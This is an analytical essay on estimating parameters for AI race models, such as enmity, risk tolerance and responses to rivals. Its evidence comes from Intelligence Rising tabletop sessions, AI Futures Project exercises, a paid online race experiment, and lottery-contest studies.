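Before playing, participants read a set of slides called *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, which includes the instruction to "try to embody the character and act as they may act". Under the rules in the slides, a team wins if it safely develops a "transformative" technology, or if its score for hard power, soft power, cyber power or budget stays at least three points ahead of everyone else's for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if anyone develops a transformative technology "with insufficient safety measures".

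A player who ignores the first instruction and just wants to win considers it equally bad if a rival wins or everyone loses, because the player fails to win in both cases. This player has an enmity of 1, whatever the person thinks about real AI companies or governments, and will deploy whenever *r*, the risk of disaster, is below *q*, the chance of losing by waiting. In the last round, when waiting means certain defeat, the player will accept any risk short of 100%.

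Players in one online session, which Gruetzemacher facilitated, later explained their choices. One of the two people playing the United States had helped negotiate an agreement to stop most AI research except safety research, then agreed to ignore Alphabet's violations of it. He said afterwards that he should have realised sooner that another team winning was better than everyone losing. He also said that he had half realised this during play, but thought he shouldn't act on it because he wanted to keep the game fun and competitive. The player representing China had asked for that role so that he could be ruthless, partly because he expected the others to be kind and thought they would benefit from the lesson.

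Alphabet's player wanted to do his forbidden research in secret but did it openly because he didn't understand how secret actions worked. He also thought the research alone would produce the most advanced AI, but that took another step. China responded by attacking Alphabet. An analyst who had only a list of the moves might think Alphabet's player was extremely bold, and couldn't tell that he had misunderstood the rules.

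#### The safety roll

When a team deploys the most advanced AI in the game, which the developers call radically transformative AI, the facilitator rolls dice to decide whether it is safe. Neither the paper nor the slides gives the odds. The slides give a rule only for ordinary actions, in which facilitators roll several six-sided dice and a five or a six is a success. If the safety roll worked the same way and one success were enough, a team would face a 67% risk of disaster with one die, 30% with three dice and 9% with six. That rule is a guess, though, and the online session just described ended with the roll of a ten-sided die. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also say that facilitators varied in how they decided whether an advanced system was safe, so the game has no single *r*, and players may have had only a vague idea of its value. According to the American player in that online session,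 Alphabet thought it "reasonably likely" that the roll would go well, while he compared backing the attempt to Russian roulette.

Often more than one team deploys on the final turn. Each then rolls separately, and the story ends badly if any system is unsafe. Three teams that each accept a 20% risk would together cause a disaster 49% of the time.

This changes the decision each team faces. Suppose a team is sure that a rival will deploy this turn, with a probability *f* of disaster. If the team waits, its expected value is (1 − *f*)(1 − *e*), because the rival wins if its system is safe. If the team deploys too, both systems have to be safe, so the expected value is (1 − *r*)(1 − *f*)*v*, where *v* is the value of a shared victory. The factor (1 − *f*) cancels, and deploying is better when

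*r* < 1 − (1 − *e*)/*v*

If a shared victory is as good as winning alone, *v* is 1 and the team deploys whenever *r* is below *e*. If it is worth halfway between winning and losing, a team with an enmity of 0.6 deploys only at risks below 43%. In either case, the rival's carelessness doesn't affect the decision. But if deploying first stops the rival from deploying at all, a careless rival is a reason to hurry. An analyst would therefore need to know who deployed and whether each team expected its rival to deploy too.

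#### The length of a delay

According to CSER, each round of the game represents two years. If a team that waits must wait a full round, it is choosing a much longer delay than the weeks or months a real company might consider for extra testing. If a rival has a 5% chance each month of finishing first, the chance of losing by waiting is 5% for a one-month delay and 71% for a two-year delay. A team with an enmity of 0.6 should then accept a risk of disaster of up to 3% to avoid waiting one month, and up to 42% to avoid waiting two years. Even with a perfect measurement of what players do in a two-year round, an analyst could infer little about a three-week delay without also knowing *q*.

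### No team delayed deployment

The result in the record that comes closest to a parameter estimate is from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who report that no team delayed deploying the most advanced AI over safety concerns, although nearly all had the choice. This is surprising because one would expect many of the players to wait, since they worked on AI governance or had come through groups worried about AI risk, and because real AI companies have sometimes held systems back.

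By the rule that a team deploys when *r* < *q* × *e*, every deployment shows that *e* is above *r*/*q*. The table gives this lower bound for a few invented values of *r* and *q*:

| Risk of disaster *r* | Bound on *e* if *q* is 50% | Bound on *e* if *q* is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.56 |

If all the teams had the same enmity, it would have to exceed the highest ratio of *r* to *q* that any of them faced. The most informative session would therefore be one where a team deployed a very dangerous system with its rivals far behind. Sessions where the system was fairly safe and a rival was about to win add almost nothing, however many there are. Since nobody recorded *r* and *q*, we can't tell which kind of session these were.

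There is also no upper bound on *e*, because only a team that waits can provide one. When every team deploys, raising *e* always makes the record more probable, so maximum likelihood never settles on a value. The analyst can still rule out low values by assuming values for the other parameters. For 43 teams to have at least a 5% chance of all deploying, each must deploy with a probability of at least 93%. Suppose *r* is 0.3, *q* is 0.5 and λ, the sharpness of the players' responses, is 50. Enmity must then be at least 0.71. If λ is 10, it must be at least 1.13, which is hard to believe, so the players probably faced a lower risk or a closer rival than in this invented example.

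#### Pausing earlier

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that pausing earlier in the game often improved outcomes. A team with constant enmity could pause early, benefit from it, and still refuse to wait at the end. Early on, rivals are far from the most advanced AI, so a team loses little by waiting. By the final turn, several teams may be able to deploy at once. With an enmity of 0.5, a team would accept a risk of up to 10% when *q* is 20%, and up to 45% when *q* is 90%.

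Early pauses might also have supplied the missing upper bound. If a team pauses when going ahead would carry a 20% risk and *q* is 30%, its enmity must be below 0.67. If it later deploys at the same 20% risk when *q* is 80%, its enmity must be above 0.25. Those two recorded decisions would have narrowed *e* more than 43 identical ones. The comparison is imperfect because a team that pauses its research early gives up less than a team that refuses to use a finished system. But a facilitator who wanted to estimate *e* should study the middle of the game at least as closely as the end.

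The finding that pauses improved outcomes is weaker evidence than it sounds. The facilitators decide much of what follows from a team's actions, and they believe that AI races are dangerous. A pause will probably help in sessions run by a facilitator who thinks it would. Teams that agree on a pause may also be more cooperative in other ways.

The online session with the broken agreement ended in an apparent exception to the no-delay result. After a war with the United States, China led a coalition with a decisive advantage in cyber power, and it chose to spend years validating safety procedures before fully deploying its AI. The session may not be among the 43, or the facilitators may not have counted the delay because the contest was already over. The choice still fits the deployment rule well, because a team that no rival can overtake has a *q* of about zero and should wait however bad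 losing would be.

### Defections and attacks

Some mid-game choices are closer to a controlled experiment than the final deployment is. When teams sign a treaty to slow down or develop AI jointly, the facilitator can run a defection check, in which each party secretly chooses whether to comply or try to cheat. Cheating is harder the more effort the parties have put into verification. All the parties choose between the same two options at once, and the difficulty of cheating differs between sessions. From records of the choices and the difficulty, an analyst could estimate how strongly verification deters cheating.

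Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that few sessions had such agreements, and that usually at least one party, from a team with significant research resources, defected. This is consistent with a large majority of parties keeping their word. If each of four parties defects independently with a probability of only 16%, at least one will defect in about half of all sessions. Someone calibrating a model of treaties would want the defection rate for each party, while someone worried about whether treaties hold might care more about the share of sessions with a defection.

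In quite a few sessions, the runner-up, usually a state together with an allied company, attacked the leader to stop it from reaching the most advanced AI. Such an attack doesn't necessarily show high enmity, even though the attacker risks war to prevent a rival's victory. According to the paper, states may attack either because national security outweighs their concern about AI safety or because they disagree with the leader about how much safety is enough. In the second case, the attacker may fear that the leader's system will cause a disaster, and a team with no enmity could attack for that reason.

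The paper says that a race almost always develops between the companies when all research is public, and that companies aiming for the most advanced AI either ignore safety until the very end or try to persuade governments to pay for it. Race models describe this behaviour. But the developers also say they designed the game so that companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early. Some of the racing is therefore an assumption of the game, and a race model calibrated to it would partly reproduce the developers' beliefs.

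### How much 43 sessions can show

Suppose that the no-delay result does measure the proportion of sessions in which a team delays deployment. If the true proportion is *p*, the chance of seeing no delays in 43 independent sessions is (1 − *p*)^43. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 7%, so the 95% upper limit is about 7%, not zero. The paper doesn't give the exact number of teams that had the choice, only that nearly all did. This matters little on its own, since with 35 sessions the limit would be 8%.

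The facilitators' memories are a bigger concern, because there are forms for only 17 sessions. Zero delays in 17 sessions would give an upper limit of about 16%. But one forgotten delay among the 43 would only raise the limit from 7% to about 11%, and a facilitator would probably remember a team refusing to deploy the most advanced AI in the game.

These limits assume that sessions are independent, but they aren't. The same facilitator explains the risk, plays the rest of the world and decides how safe each system is, so sessions under one facilitator may resemble one another. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. It is 0 if sessions under the same facilitator are no more alike than any others and 1 if they are identical. To adjust for it, statisticians divide the number of sessions by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of sessions per facilitator.

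With three equal groups, *m* is 14.3. If ρ is 0.2, the divisor is 3.7 and the 43 sessions count as about 12 independent ones. The upper limit on the proportion of sessions with a delay is then between 22% and 23%. The adjustment is only approximate when the count is zero, and the real groups were unequal and overlapped. Nobody has measured ρ for this game, so 0.2 is only an illustration, and the table also includes a higher value.

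| Sessions included | Independent sessions they count as | Upper limit on proportion with a delay |
|---|---|---|
| All 43, independent | 43 | 7% |
| The 17 with forms, independent | 17 | 16% |
| All 43, correlation 0.2 | about 12 | 22–23% |
| All 43, correlation 0.5 | about 6 | 41% |
| The four with AI companies, independent | 4 | 53% |

The last row may matter most to anyone modelling AI companies. Even if no team in those four sessions delayed, the data would still be consistent with people at AI companies delaying about half the time.

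Counting teams instead of sessions wouldn't help much, since the teams in a session hear the same briefing and react to each other. The adjustment also doesn't account for what all three facilitators have in common. They designed the game together and kept comparing notes, so more sessions run by them would not show how an outside facilitator's sessions would differ.

#### Comparing two versions of the game

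Race models usually need estimates of how behaviour changes with circumstances, such as a third competitor or a safer rival. Estimating such changes takes far more data than estimating a single proportion. If teams delayed in 5% of sessions of one version of the game and 20% of sessions of another, an experimenter would need about 75 independent sessions of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The facilitators ran about 11 sessions a year, so these 150 sessions would take them more than 13 years.

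Shorter sessions would help, but Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* reports that a session takes four to five hours, or about three in abbreviated form. Gruetzemacher told Axios that the team had spent a lot of time on a shorter version and that "it just doesn't work". He also said that who holds power in the United States is one of the biggest variables in the game. An experimenter would have to fix or randomise it.

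Having each facilitator run both versions of the game equally often would reduce the problem of resemblance between sessions, because habits that affect both versions equally would cancel out of the comparison. If Avin ran one version and Fox the other, nobody could separate the effect of the third competitor from the effect of the facilitator. The existing records can't support even a rough comparison of this kind, because the developers made only small changes to the rules over the period. In 2023 they made a larger change by adding a chart of policies for governing AI, but they left the sessions that used it out of the paper.

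### Games that tell players what to want

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used for his model, runs its own tabletop exercises. Players take the parts of governments, AI companies, the safety community and others, and one person plays the AI systems. In some sessions the designers assign goals to certain players. In one session, the US administration was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the designers expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In a second session, the US administration was ordinary, while China was worried and competent and regarded American dominance in AI as unacceptable. The AIs won that session easily.

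Suppose an analyst estimated China's enmity from the second session. The instructions made both a disaster and an American victory unacceptable to China, so if the player followed them, the estimate should be near 1. But this would only recover the instructions. If the estimate were 0.4, the analyst would learn that the player had misread the role or played it badly, and nothing about China. Some of the people involved thought afterwards that China could have played more boldly, which suggests that skill also affects the choices.

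The instructions in the first session concern beliefs more than enmity. An administration that is very worried about AI thinks that *r* is high, and it might agree to a pause even if it badly wanted to beat China. The other players in both sessions had no such instructions and acted as they expected their characters to act. Their choices could show what well-informed people expect of AI companies, and a modeller might find that useful as a forecast.

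The exercise also handles the risk of disaster differently from Intelligence Rising. Whoever plays the AI draws its goals from a set that includes some hostile to human interests and some benign, so the designers could calculate the chance that the AI is hostile. That chance still wouldn't be *r*, because a hostile AI might fail and the outcome depends on how well a person plays it. But the draw happens before play and in the same way each time, so it doesn't depend on a facilitator's judgement. If the designers published the odds and asked each team to guess them, the sessions would provide some evidence of the teams' beliefs.

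Comparing the two sessions can't isolate the effect of assigned preferences. There was only one session of each kind, and the second differed from the first both in which country was worried and in which had the computing power to make an offer. China had far less computing power, so it had little to offer an American government that was unwilling to pause. The exercises are better for exploring what would follow from given preferences than for discovering which preferences people have.

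Other designers write preferences into their games. *AGI development role playing game* describes a variant inspired by Intelligence Rising, for 8 to 20 players in four groups. The people running it give each group secret goals, resources and weaknesses that are supposed to resemble real life, and players must act in line with them. Any enmity inferred from the players' choices would largely have been written in by the game makers. This is deliberate, and sensible for a game meant to entertain.

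A designer could leave out goals and victory conditions. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* describes this option, for a game of around 50 people, as feeling more "scientific". The design still includes a way to win, because the game would otherwise be unsatisfying to play. The article also notes that victory conditions can encourage players to contain the AI while sabotaging each other. Someone who wants to measure preferences would probably have to accept the less satisfying game, or pay people to play it.

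Replacing the players with AI models would remove the limits on time and numbers. *AGI multi agent alignment simulation* describes a simulated race between Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, apparently with AI models making the companies' decisions, and compares the results with the themes from Intelligence Rising. A computer could run thousands of such sessions with *r* and *q* varied at random. The estimates would describe the AI models, and applying them to the people who run those four companies would require separate evidence that the models and those people behave alike.

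## A paid experiment on an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people recruited online play an AI race for money under fixed rules, so the race did not depend on a facilitator's judgement. The experiment is part of a project that aims to check the predictions of race models and help researchers build more realistic ones, according to Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*.

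### How the race worked

Each participant represented a company in a "technological race" against one randomly chosen rival. The instructions never mentioned AI. In every round, both players chose at the same moment between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. They also earned units of money in each round:

| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
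|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

These payoffs come from a model in the tradition of *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier paper on AI races. Each round, the two companies share a benefit of 4 units in proportion to their speed, and a company that chooses Safe pays 1 unit for its precautions. Unsafe therefore earns 1.4 units more per round than Safe, whatever the rival does.

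The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average and nobody knew which round would be the last. The instructions gave the average as ten, an arithmetic mistake that the authors noticed only when they analysed the data. The player with more steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Choices made for a £2 prize may not tell us anything about a race with enormous stakes.

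Choosing Unsafe also raised a player's risk of a "setback", which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race, including the prize. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the experimenters set at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 90%, a player who chose Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 60% risk.

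Only the winner, or both players after a tie, could suffer a setback. A player who finished behind kept the money from the rounds, no matter how many of them were Unsafe. This rule greatly affects how the results should be interpreted.

Before the race, each participant chose one of six coin flips. The safest paid 28 units whatever happened, and the riskiest paid either 2 or 70. This choice measured their risk preference independently of the race. Participants also had to pass a comprehension test within five attempts. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished, and most of the others ran out of time at some stage.

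### The effect of the setback risk

Before collecting data, the authors publicly registered their hypotheses and planned analyses. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They added the 10% group later, after the first results had differed from their model's predictions and a revised model had suggested that a lower risk would make more difference. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices from the second round onwards:

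| Maximum setback risk | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collected | Nov 2024 and July 2025 | June and July 2024 | Aug and Oct 2024 |
| People analysed | 97 | 105 | 136 |
| Share from South Africa | 69% | 23% | 43% |
| Unsafe choices | 64% | 56% | 56% |

People behaved almost identically at maximum risks of 60% and 90%. Given the published figures, a rough 95% confidence interval excludes a difference of more than about ten percentage points, even if we assume that the two members of each pair behaved identically. By contrast, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, report that their evolutionary model, in its standard setting, predicts 98% Unsafe choices at 60% and 2% at 90%. In the 90% group, a winner who chose Unsafe at the average rate lost everything about half the time.

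The evidence for a difference between the 10% group and the others is weaker. A simple comparison of participants' averages makes it statistically significant, with p-values of 0.027 and 0.016 after correction for multiple tests. But this comparison counts the two members of a pair as independent, although they were reacting to each other. When the authors grouped the data by pair and controlled for sex, age, nationality and risk preference, the differences were no longer significant. (One figure caption in the paper has the direction reversed, with less Unsafe play at 10%.)

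Besides the risk they faced, the groups differed in nationality and recruitment date. Two-thirds of the 10% group were South African, compared with under a quarter of the 60% group. An analysis could adjust for nationality, at least roughly, but not for date, because each group was recruited at a different time. About a third of the people recruited for the 10% group dropped out or were excluded, compared with a fifth for the 60% group. None of this proves that the eight-point difference is spurious, but a modeller shouldn't treat it as a measured response to risk.

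### Coming second on purpose

The payoffs show why a high rate of Unsafe choices does not imply a strong wish to win. The table gives a player's average earnings, in units, against two kinds of rival in a nine-round race. The calculation is not in the paper, but it uses only the paper's rules.

| Rival | Player's choices | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Unsafe | Unsafe in all nine rounds | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
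| Always Unsafe | Unsafe in eight rounds, Safe in one | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| Always Unsafe | Safe in all nine rounds | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Always Safe | Unsafe in all nine rounds | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Safe | Unsafe in one round, Safe in eight | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |
| Always Safe | Safe in all nine rounds | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |

In the 90% column, if the rival always chooses Unsafe, a player who does the same ties. Each gets 18 units from the rounds and 50 from the prize but has only a 10% chance of keeping them, for an average of 6.8 units. A player who chooses Safe just once finishes half a step behind, so they win no prize and face no setback. They keep 0.6 units from the Safe round and 16 from the other eight, about 17 in all. Choosing Safe every time earns only about 5.

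The most profitable choice in this situation is therefore to come second on purpose while choosing Unsafe 89% of the time. An analyst who saw only the rate of Unsafe choices would mistake this player for someone desperate to win. Fernández Domingos and Han point out the same incentive to come second. At a 90% maximum, the only equilibrium among the four strategies they consider is to start Safe and then copy the rival's last move. Against an Unsafe rival, this keeps the player permanently half a step behind, where the setback cannot affect them.

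A player who chooses Unsafe in all nine rounds gives up 9.8 units, or about 20p, compared with coming second. If the player enjoys finishing level even when a setback follows, these choices suggest a wish to win worth at least 9.8 units. If a setback spoils the pleasure, the player enjoys it only one time in ten, so the same choices suggest it is worth at least 98 units, nearly as much as the prize. The player may also have expected the rival to slow down, or missed the rule that losers are safe from setbacks.

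When the maximum risk is 60%, always choosing Unsafe gives a 40% chance of 68 units and otherwise nothing, an average of 27.2 units. Coming second gives a certain 16.6. A risk-neutral player would prefer the gamble, while a player whose utility is the square root of the money would prefer the certain 16.6. Someone who always chooses Unsafe might therefore be risk-neutral, or might be risk-averse but keen to win.

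In the 10% group, some choices made almost no difference to earnings. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player wins with any number of Unsafe rounds from one to nine, and average earnings stay between 109.2 and 109.6 units, a difference of less than a penny. Each extra Unsafe round adds 1.4 units but also raises the risk of a setback, which lowers average earnings by about the same amount.

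#### Why measured risk preference predicted nothing

Choices between the coin flips did not predict Unsafe choices in the race. The coefficient in the regressions is close to zero and slightly negative, so people who took bigger gambles were, if anything, less likely to choose Unsafe. Pham and colleagues reanalysed the same data and found a correlation of −0.015 between the gamble a person chose and their rate of Unsafe play.

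This could mean, as Fernández Domingos and Han interpret it, that risk tolerance matters less in a race than the rival's behaviour. But Unsafe is not always the riskier choice in this game. Against an always-Unsafe rival at 90%, a daring player might choose Unsafe nine times out of nine and a cautious one eight times, so their rates would barely reflect their different preferences. Against an always-Safe rival, both might choose Unsafe only once. Testing whether risk tolerance matters would require comparing situations where the cautious and daring choices clearly differ.

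The measure may still capture something about how people play. Pham and colleagues grouped participants by their pattern of moves in the first five rounds, and the gambles participants had chosen differed between the groups (p = 0.001). They ran this analysis after seeing the data, so it needs repeating, but the result fits the idea that risk preference affects how people play the race more than how often they choose Unsafe.

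### Reacting to the rival's last move

The strongest pattern in the experiment is that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had. The authors estimated a logit regression on 2,888 decisions, from the second round onward, by 338 people in 172 pairs. In a version without interactions, an Unsafe move by the rival raised the log odds of an Unsafe reply by 0.86, so someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it 70% of the time.

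Other versions of the regression give smaller effects. With interactions included, the coefficient is about 0.6 for a player who has just chosen Safe and is level with the rival, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 65%. The preregistered regression, which allows each pair its own underlying tendency to choose Unsafe, gives 0.28 for the same situation (p = 0.057), an increase from 50% to 57%. The two approaches differ even more on the effect of the player's own last move, which is unclear in the first and strongly negative in the second.

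A player's own recklessness may explain part of the association. Suppose Anna tends to choose Unsafe, and Ben responds by choosing it too. If Anna then chooses Unsafe again, her choice adds to the estimated effect of Ben's move, although she might have made it anyway. Controlling for differences between pairs removes some of this error, but may also remove some of the real effect, since a pair can become reckless because its members copy each other. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their coefficients do not isolate the causal effect of one round on the next.

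The experiment's design allows a cleaner test. Rivals were matched at random, so a rival's first move cannot depend on anything about the player. If people chose Unsafe more often in the second round after their rival first chose Unsafe, the difference would be a causal effect. This test uses only one decision per person, but with over 300 people it would probably be precise enough to show whether the true effect is closer to 70% or to 57%.

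Even a real effect could have more than one explanation. After a rival's Unsafe move, a player may expect the rival to keep rushing, which raises *q*, the chance of losing by waiting. The player may also be retaliating, or have concluded that Unsafe is the sensible way to play. The experimenters asked participants whether they had expected their competitor to choose Safe or Unsafe more often, but only in a free-text survey afterwards.

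### Does falling behind make people reckless?

The paper's title refers to a different result, that people choose Unsafe more when they are behind, and there is much less evidence for it. In the regression that includes each player's first move, being one step further ahead lowers the log odds of choosing Unsafe by 0.296 (p = 0.048). Without the first move, the reduction is 0.238 (p = 0.113), and in the registered regression it is 0.286 (p = 0.064). A player falls a full step behind by choosing Safe in two more rounds than the rival, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%.

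The authors analyzed race position after their registered hypotheses had failed, and they call this analysis exploratory. A p-value of 0.048 is weak evidence when it comes from one of several versions of an analysis.

The coefficient also applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. Adding up the published coefficients gives the effect of a one-step lead in each of the four cases:

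| Previous round | Effect of a one-step lead on the log odds of Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.3 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.1 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.2 |
| Both Unsafe | +0.2 |

Players chose Unsafe in 58% of the decisions analysed, so the last two rows cover more than half of them. In those rows, players who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe, and players who had fallen behind were less likely to. The version without interactions, which averages over all four cases, has a small positive coefficient of 0.106 (p < 0.1). The abstract's statement that being ahead reduces Unsafe play while falling behind increases it is true of only part of the data.

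The best defence of the headline is that reckless players tend to take the lead because they choose Unsafe more often, so their recklessness could hide a calming effect of being ahead. Pham and colleagues raise this problem when they analyse AI models playing the same game. The published coefficients fit this explanation. Controlling for each player's first move, a crude measure of recklessness, lowers the average coefficient from 0.106 to 0.065 and the Safe–Safe coefficient from −0.238 to −0.296. A better measure might lower both further.

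Pham and colleagues also refitted the regression on the published data and got −0.295 instead of −0.296. The original study's two authors were involved in this work. The agreement shows that the calculation is correct, not that the pattern would appear again with new participants. When Pham and colleagues sorted the participants into four types, only 5.6% were "catch-up" players, though the sorting was noisy.

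An experimenter could settle the matter by giving a randomly chosen player in each pair a one-step head start. The first round of the existing data can't replace this experiment, because the gap after one round depends entirely on the two moves just made, so the effect of the gap can't be separated from the effect of the moves.

A real effect of falling behind would still not show that people fear losing, because someone who cared only about money would also choose Unsafe when hopelessly behind and Safe when comfortably ahead. A player who is certain to finish second earns 1.4 units more per round by choosing Unsafe and runs no risk. A player who is certain to win gains the same 1.4 units, but in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, each extra Unsafe choice adds ten percentage points to the risk of losing more than 100 units.

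### The fitted model

To explain these patterns, the authors built an evolutionary model with four strategies, in which successful strategies spread through a population by imitation. Always Safe and Always Unsafe ignore the rival. Conditionally Safe starts with Safe and Conditionally Antisocial Safe starts with Unsafe, and both then copy the rival's previous move.

The model first calculates the average earnings of each strategy against every other. Then, at each step, someone using strategy B compares its earnings, *f*(B), with those of another person's strategy A, and switches to A with probability

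1 / (1 + exp(−β(*f*(A) − *f*(B))))

The strength of selection, β, measures how much differences in earnings affect people's decisions to imitate. Occasionally a person instead switches strategy at random, at the mutation rate μ. The model gives the long-run frequency of each strategy, and these frequencies determine the share of Unsafe choices.

With β = 2, people almost always copy a strategy that earns a few units more, and the model predicts the sharp drop that did not happen. The best fit, with μ set at 0.05 to allow for more noise, has β = 0.01. At this β, earnings barely influence which strategies spread. A strategy that earns 10 units more is copied 52.5% of the time, and one that earns 50 units more (half the prize) is copied only 62% of the time.

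It is unsurprising that such a noisy model fits. If all four strategies are equally common, exactly half of all choices are Unsafe, because swapping Safe and Unsafe turns each strategy into another of the four. The observed rates of 64%, 56% and 56% are not far from that, so the model only has to move its prediction slightly upwards, and slightly further at the lowest risk, where Unsafe pays best. The paper's claim that the model captures the qualitative pattern is fair, but three rates, two of them nearly equal, are a weak test.

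Nobody in the experiment imitated anyone in the way the model describes. Each person ran one race and saw one rival's earnings, with no later race in which to adopt a more successful strategy. *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues, 2010) measured β and μ directly in a setting that resembles such a model. In that study, 400 students played a repeated game of cooperation in groups of 16, and each could compare their earnings with those of four neighbours. Students were more likely to switch strategy when a neighbour using the other one had earned more. When all their neighbours were using the same strategy as they were, they still switched about a quarter of the time. Unlike these measurements of observed behaviour, the 0.01 and 0.05 in the race experiment describe a hypothetical population whose average happens to match the participants'.

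Neither number measures risk tolerance or the value of winning. The model assumes that strategies spread according to average earnings in units, so its players are risk-neutral and get nothing from winning beyond the money. If the real participants disliked risk, enjoyed winning or misunderstood the rules, the model could fit their choices only by adding noise. A low β might therefore mean that people ignored the money or cared about things the model leaves out.

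The value of β also depends on the currency in which payoffs are measured. A β of 0.01 per unit is the same as 0.5 per pound, or 1 if the prize is set to 1, as it might be in a race model with outcomes from 0 to 1. Using 0.01 in such a model would make its players a hundred times less responsive than the fit implies.

### Can AI models stand in for the participants?

Pham and colleagues had AI models play the same two-player race, which lets us check whether simulated players resemble real ones. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. Among seven AI models, the rate ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54%, but about half of its games fit none of the eleven common patterns of play, all of which appeared in the human games.

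The AI models' choices also varied much more with the character they were assigned than people's choices did with the gamble they had chosen. Telling a model it was playing a very risk-seeking executive instead of a very cautious one raised its rate of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points. Among people, the average rate stayed between 49% and 62% whichever gamble they had chosen. In a separate test of whether a model could follow the game, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but worked out the effect of a move correctly only 22% of the time. Larger models might do better at this.

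### What a calibrator can use

The most useful result for someone setting the parameters of a race model is that people did not respond to an increase in private risk from 60% to 90%. A model whose players are meant to behave like these participants should not make them drop Unsafe development once the risk passes some threshold. The result covers only a risk that falls on the winner, while most race models, including Armstrong and colleagues', are about disasters that harm everyone.

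The reaction to a rival's last move is also worth including as a range. A modeller could assume that a rival's Unsafe move raises a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to between 57% and 70%, and check whether the model's conclusions change within this range, though it would be better to re-estimate the effect from the second round first. The effect of falling behind should have a range that includes zero.

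The model's players should also differ from one another and make choices that are hard to predict. Pham and colleagues' statistical model predicted people's choices from both players' moves, the gap between the players, the risk and the round number, with a balanced accuracy of 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. A model with one representative player would leave out most of what happened in the experiment.

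The study doesn't estimate enmity, *e*. If no setback follows, a player who narrowly loses a nine-round race gets 9 to 17 units and the winner gets 110 to 118, so the rules alone make *e* about 0.9 for a risk-neutral player who cares only about money. A wish to win would raise *e*, but the experimenters never varied the prize or the payment for coming second, so the data can't be used to estimate by how much.

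Besides varying the payments and eliciting beliefs, the experimenters could recruit all the groups at the same time. They could also let the winner's setback wipe out the loser's earnings, as a disaster would in a race model. Against an always-Unsafe rival at a 90% maximum, deliberately coming second would then be worth about 1.7 units instead of 16.6. The original experiment collected 172 pairs, four times the number of Intelligence Rising sessions described above, and paid each participant at most £7, so all these changes together would be affordable.

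## Contest experiments and the value of winning

The AI race experiment could not show how much people would pay just to win, beyond the value of the prize, but economists have estimated this amount in simpler contests. They call it the utility of winning, *w*.

### The lottery contest

In a lottery contest, *n* players compete for a prize worth *v*. Each player makes a bid, pays it whether or not they win, and wins with a probability equal to their share of all the bids. Gordon Tullock proposed this model in 1980, and economists use it to model lobbying and research races, where losers don't get their money back.

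Suppose a player bids *b* and the others bid *B* in total. The player expects to earn *v* × *b*/(*b* + *B*) − *b*. Bidding a penny more raises the expected prize by *v* × *B*/(*b* + *B*)² pennies and costs one penny, so the best bid is where that expression equals 1. If all players bid the same amount, *B* is (*n* − 1)*b*, and the equilibrium bid is

*b* = (*n* − 1)*v*/*n*²

With two players and a prize of $8, each should bid $2. For a player who also enjoys winning, the prize is really worth *v* + *w*, so the bid becomes (*n* − 1)(*v* + *w*)/*n*². Solving for *w* gives

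*w* = *n*²*b*/(*n* − 1) − *v*

In *Impulsive Behavior in Competition* (Sheremeta, 2016), 184 students played this two-person contest once for an $8 prize and could bid up to $10. The average bid was $3.62, and 79% of bids were above $2. With *n* = 2, the formula gives *w* = 4 × $3.62 − $8 = $6.48, so winning itself would be worth 81% as much as the prize.

*w*/*v* is the overbidding rate, the proportion by which the average bid exceeds the equilibrium bid. In *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, Sheremeta (2013) reviewed 30 lottery-contest studies, 28 of which found significant overbidding. The median rate was 72%, and the significant rates ranged from 10% to 256%. If the wish to win were the only cause, *w* in those 28 studies would range from a tenth of the prize to about two and a half times as much as the prize.

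#### Beliefs cannot explain it

In the deployment problem, an analyst who did not know the player's beliefs could not determine enmity. In the lottery contest, the analyst can find a lower bound on *w* without knowing those beliefs. A player who bids *b* and expects the others to bid *B* must have *v* + *w* = (*b* + *B*)²/*B*. This sum has a minimum of 4*b*, reached when *B* equals *b*. Therefore *w* is at least 4*b* − *v* whatever the player expects, and a $4 bid for an $8 prize implies a *w* of at least $8.

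Sheremeta also asked the students to guess their rival's bid and paid $2 for a correct guess. Given their guesses, 91% bid more than someone who cared only about money would have.

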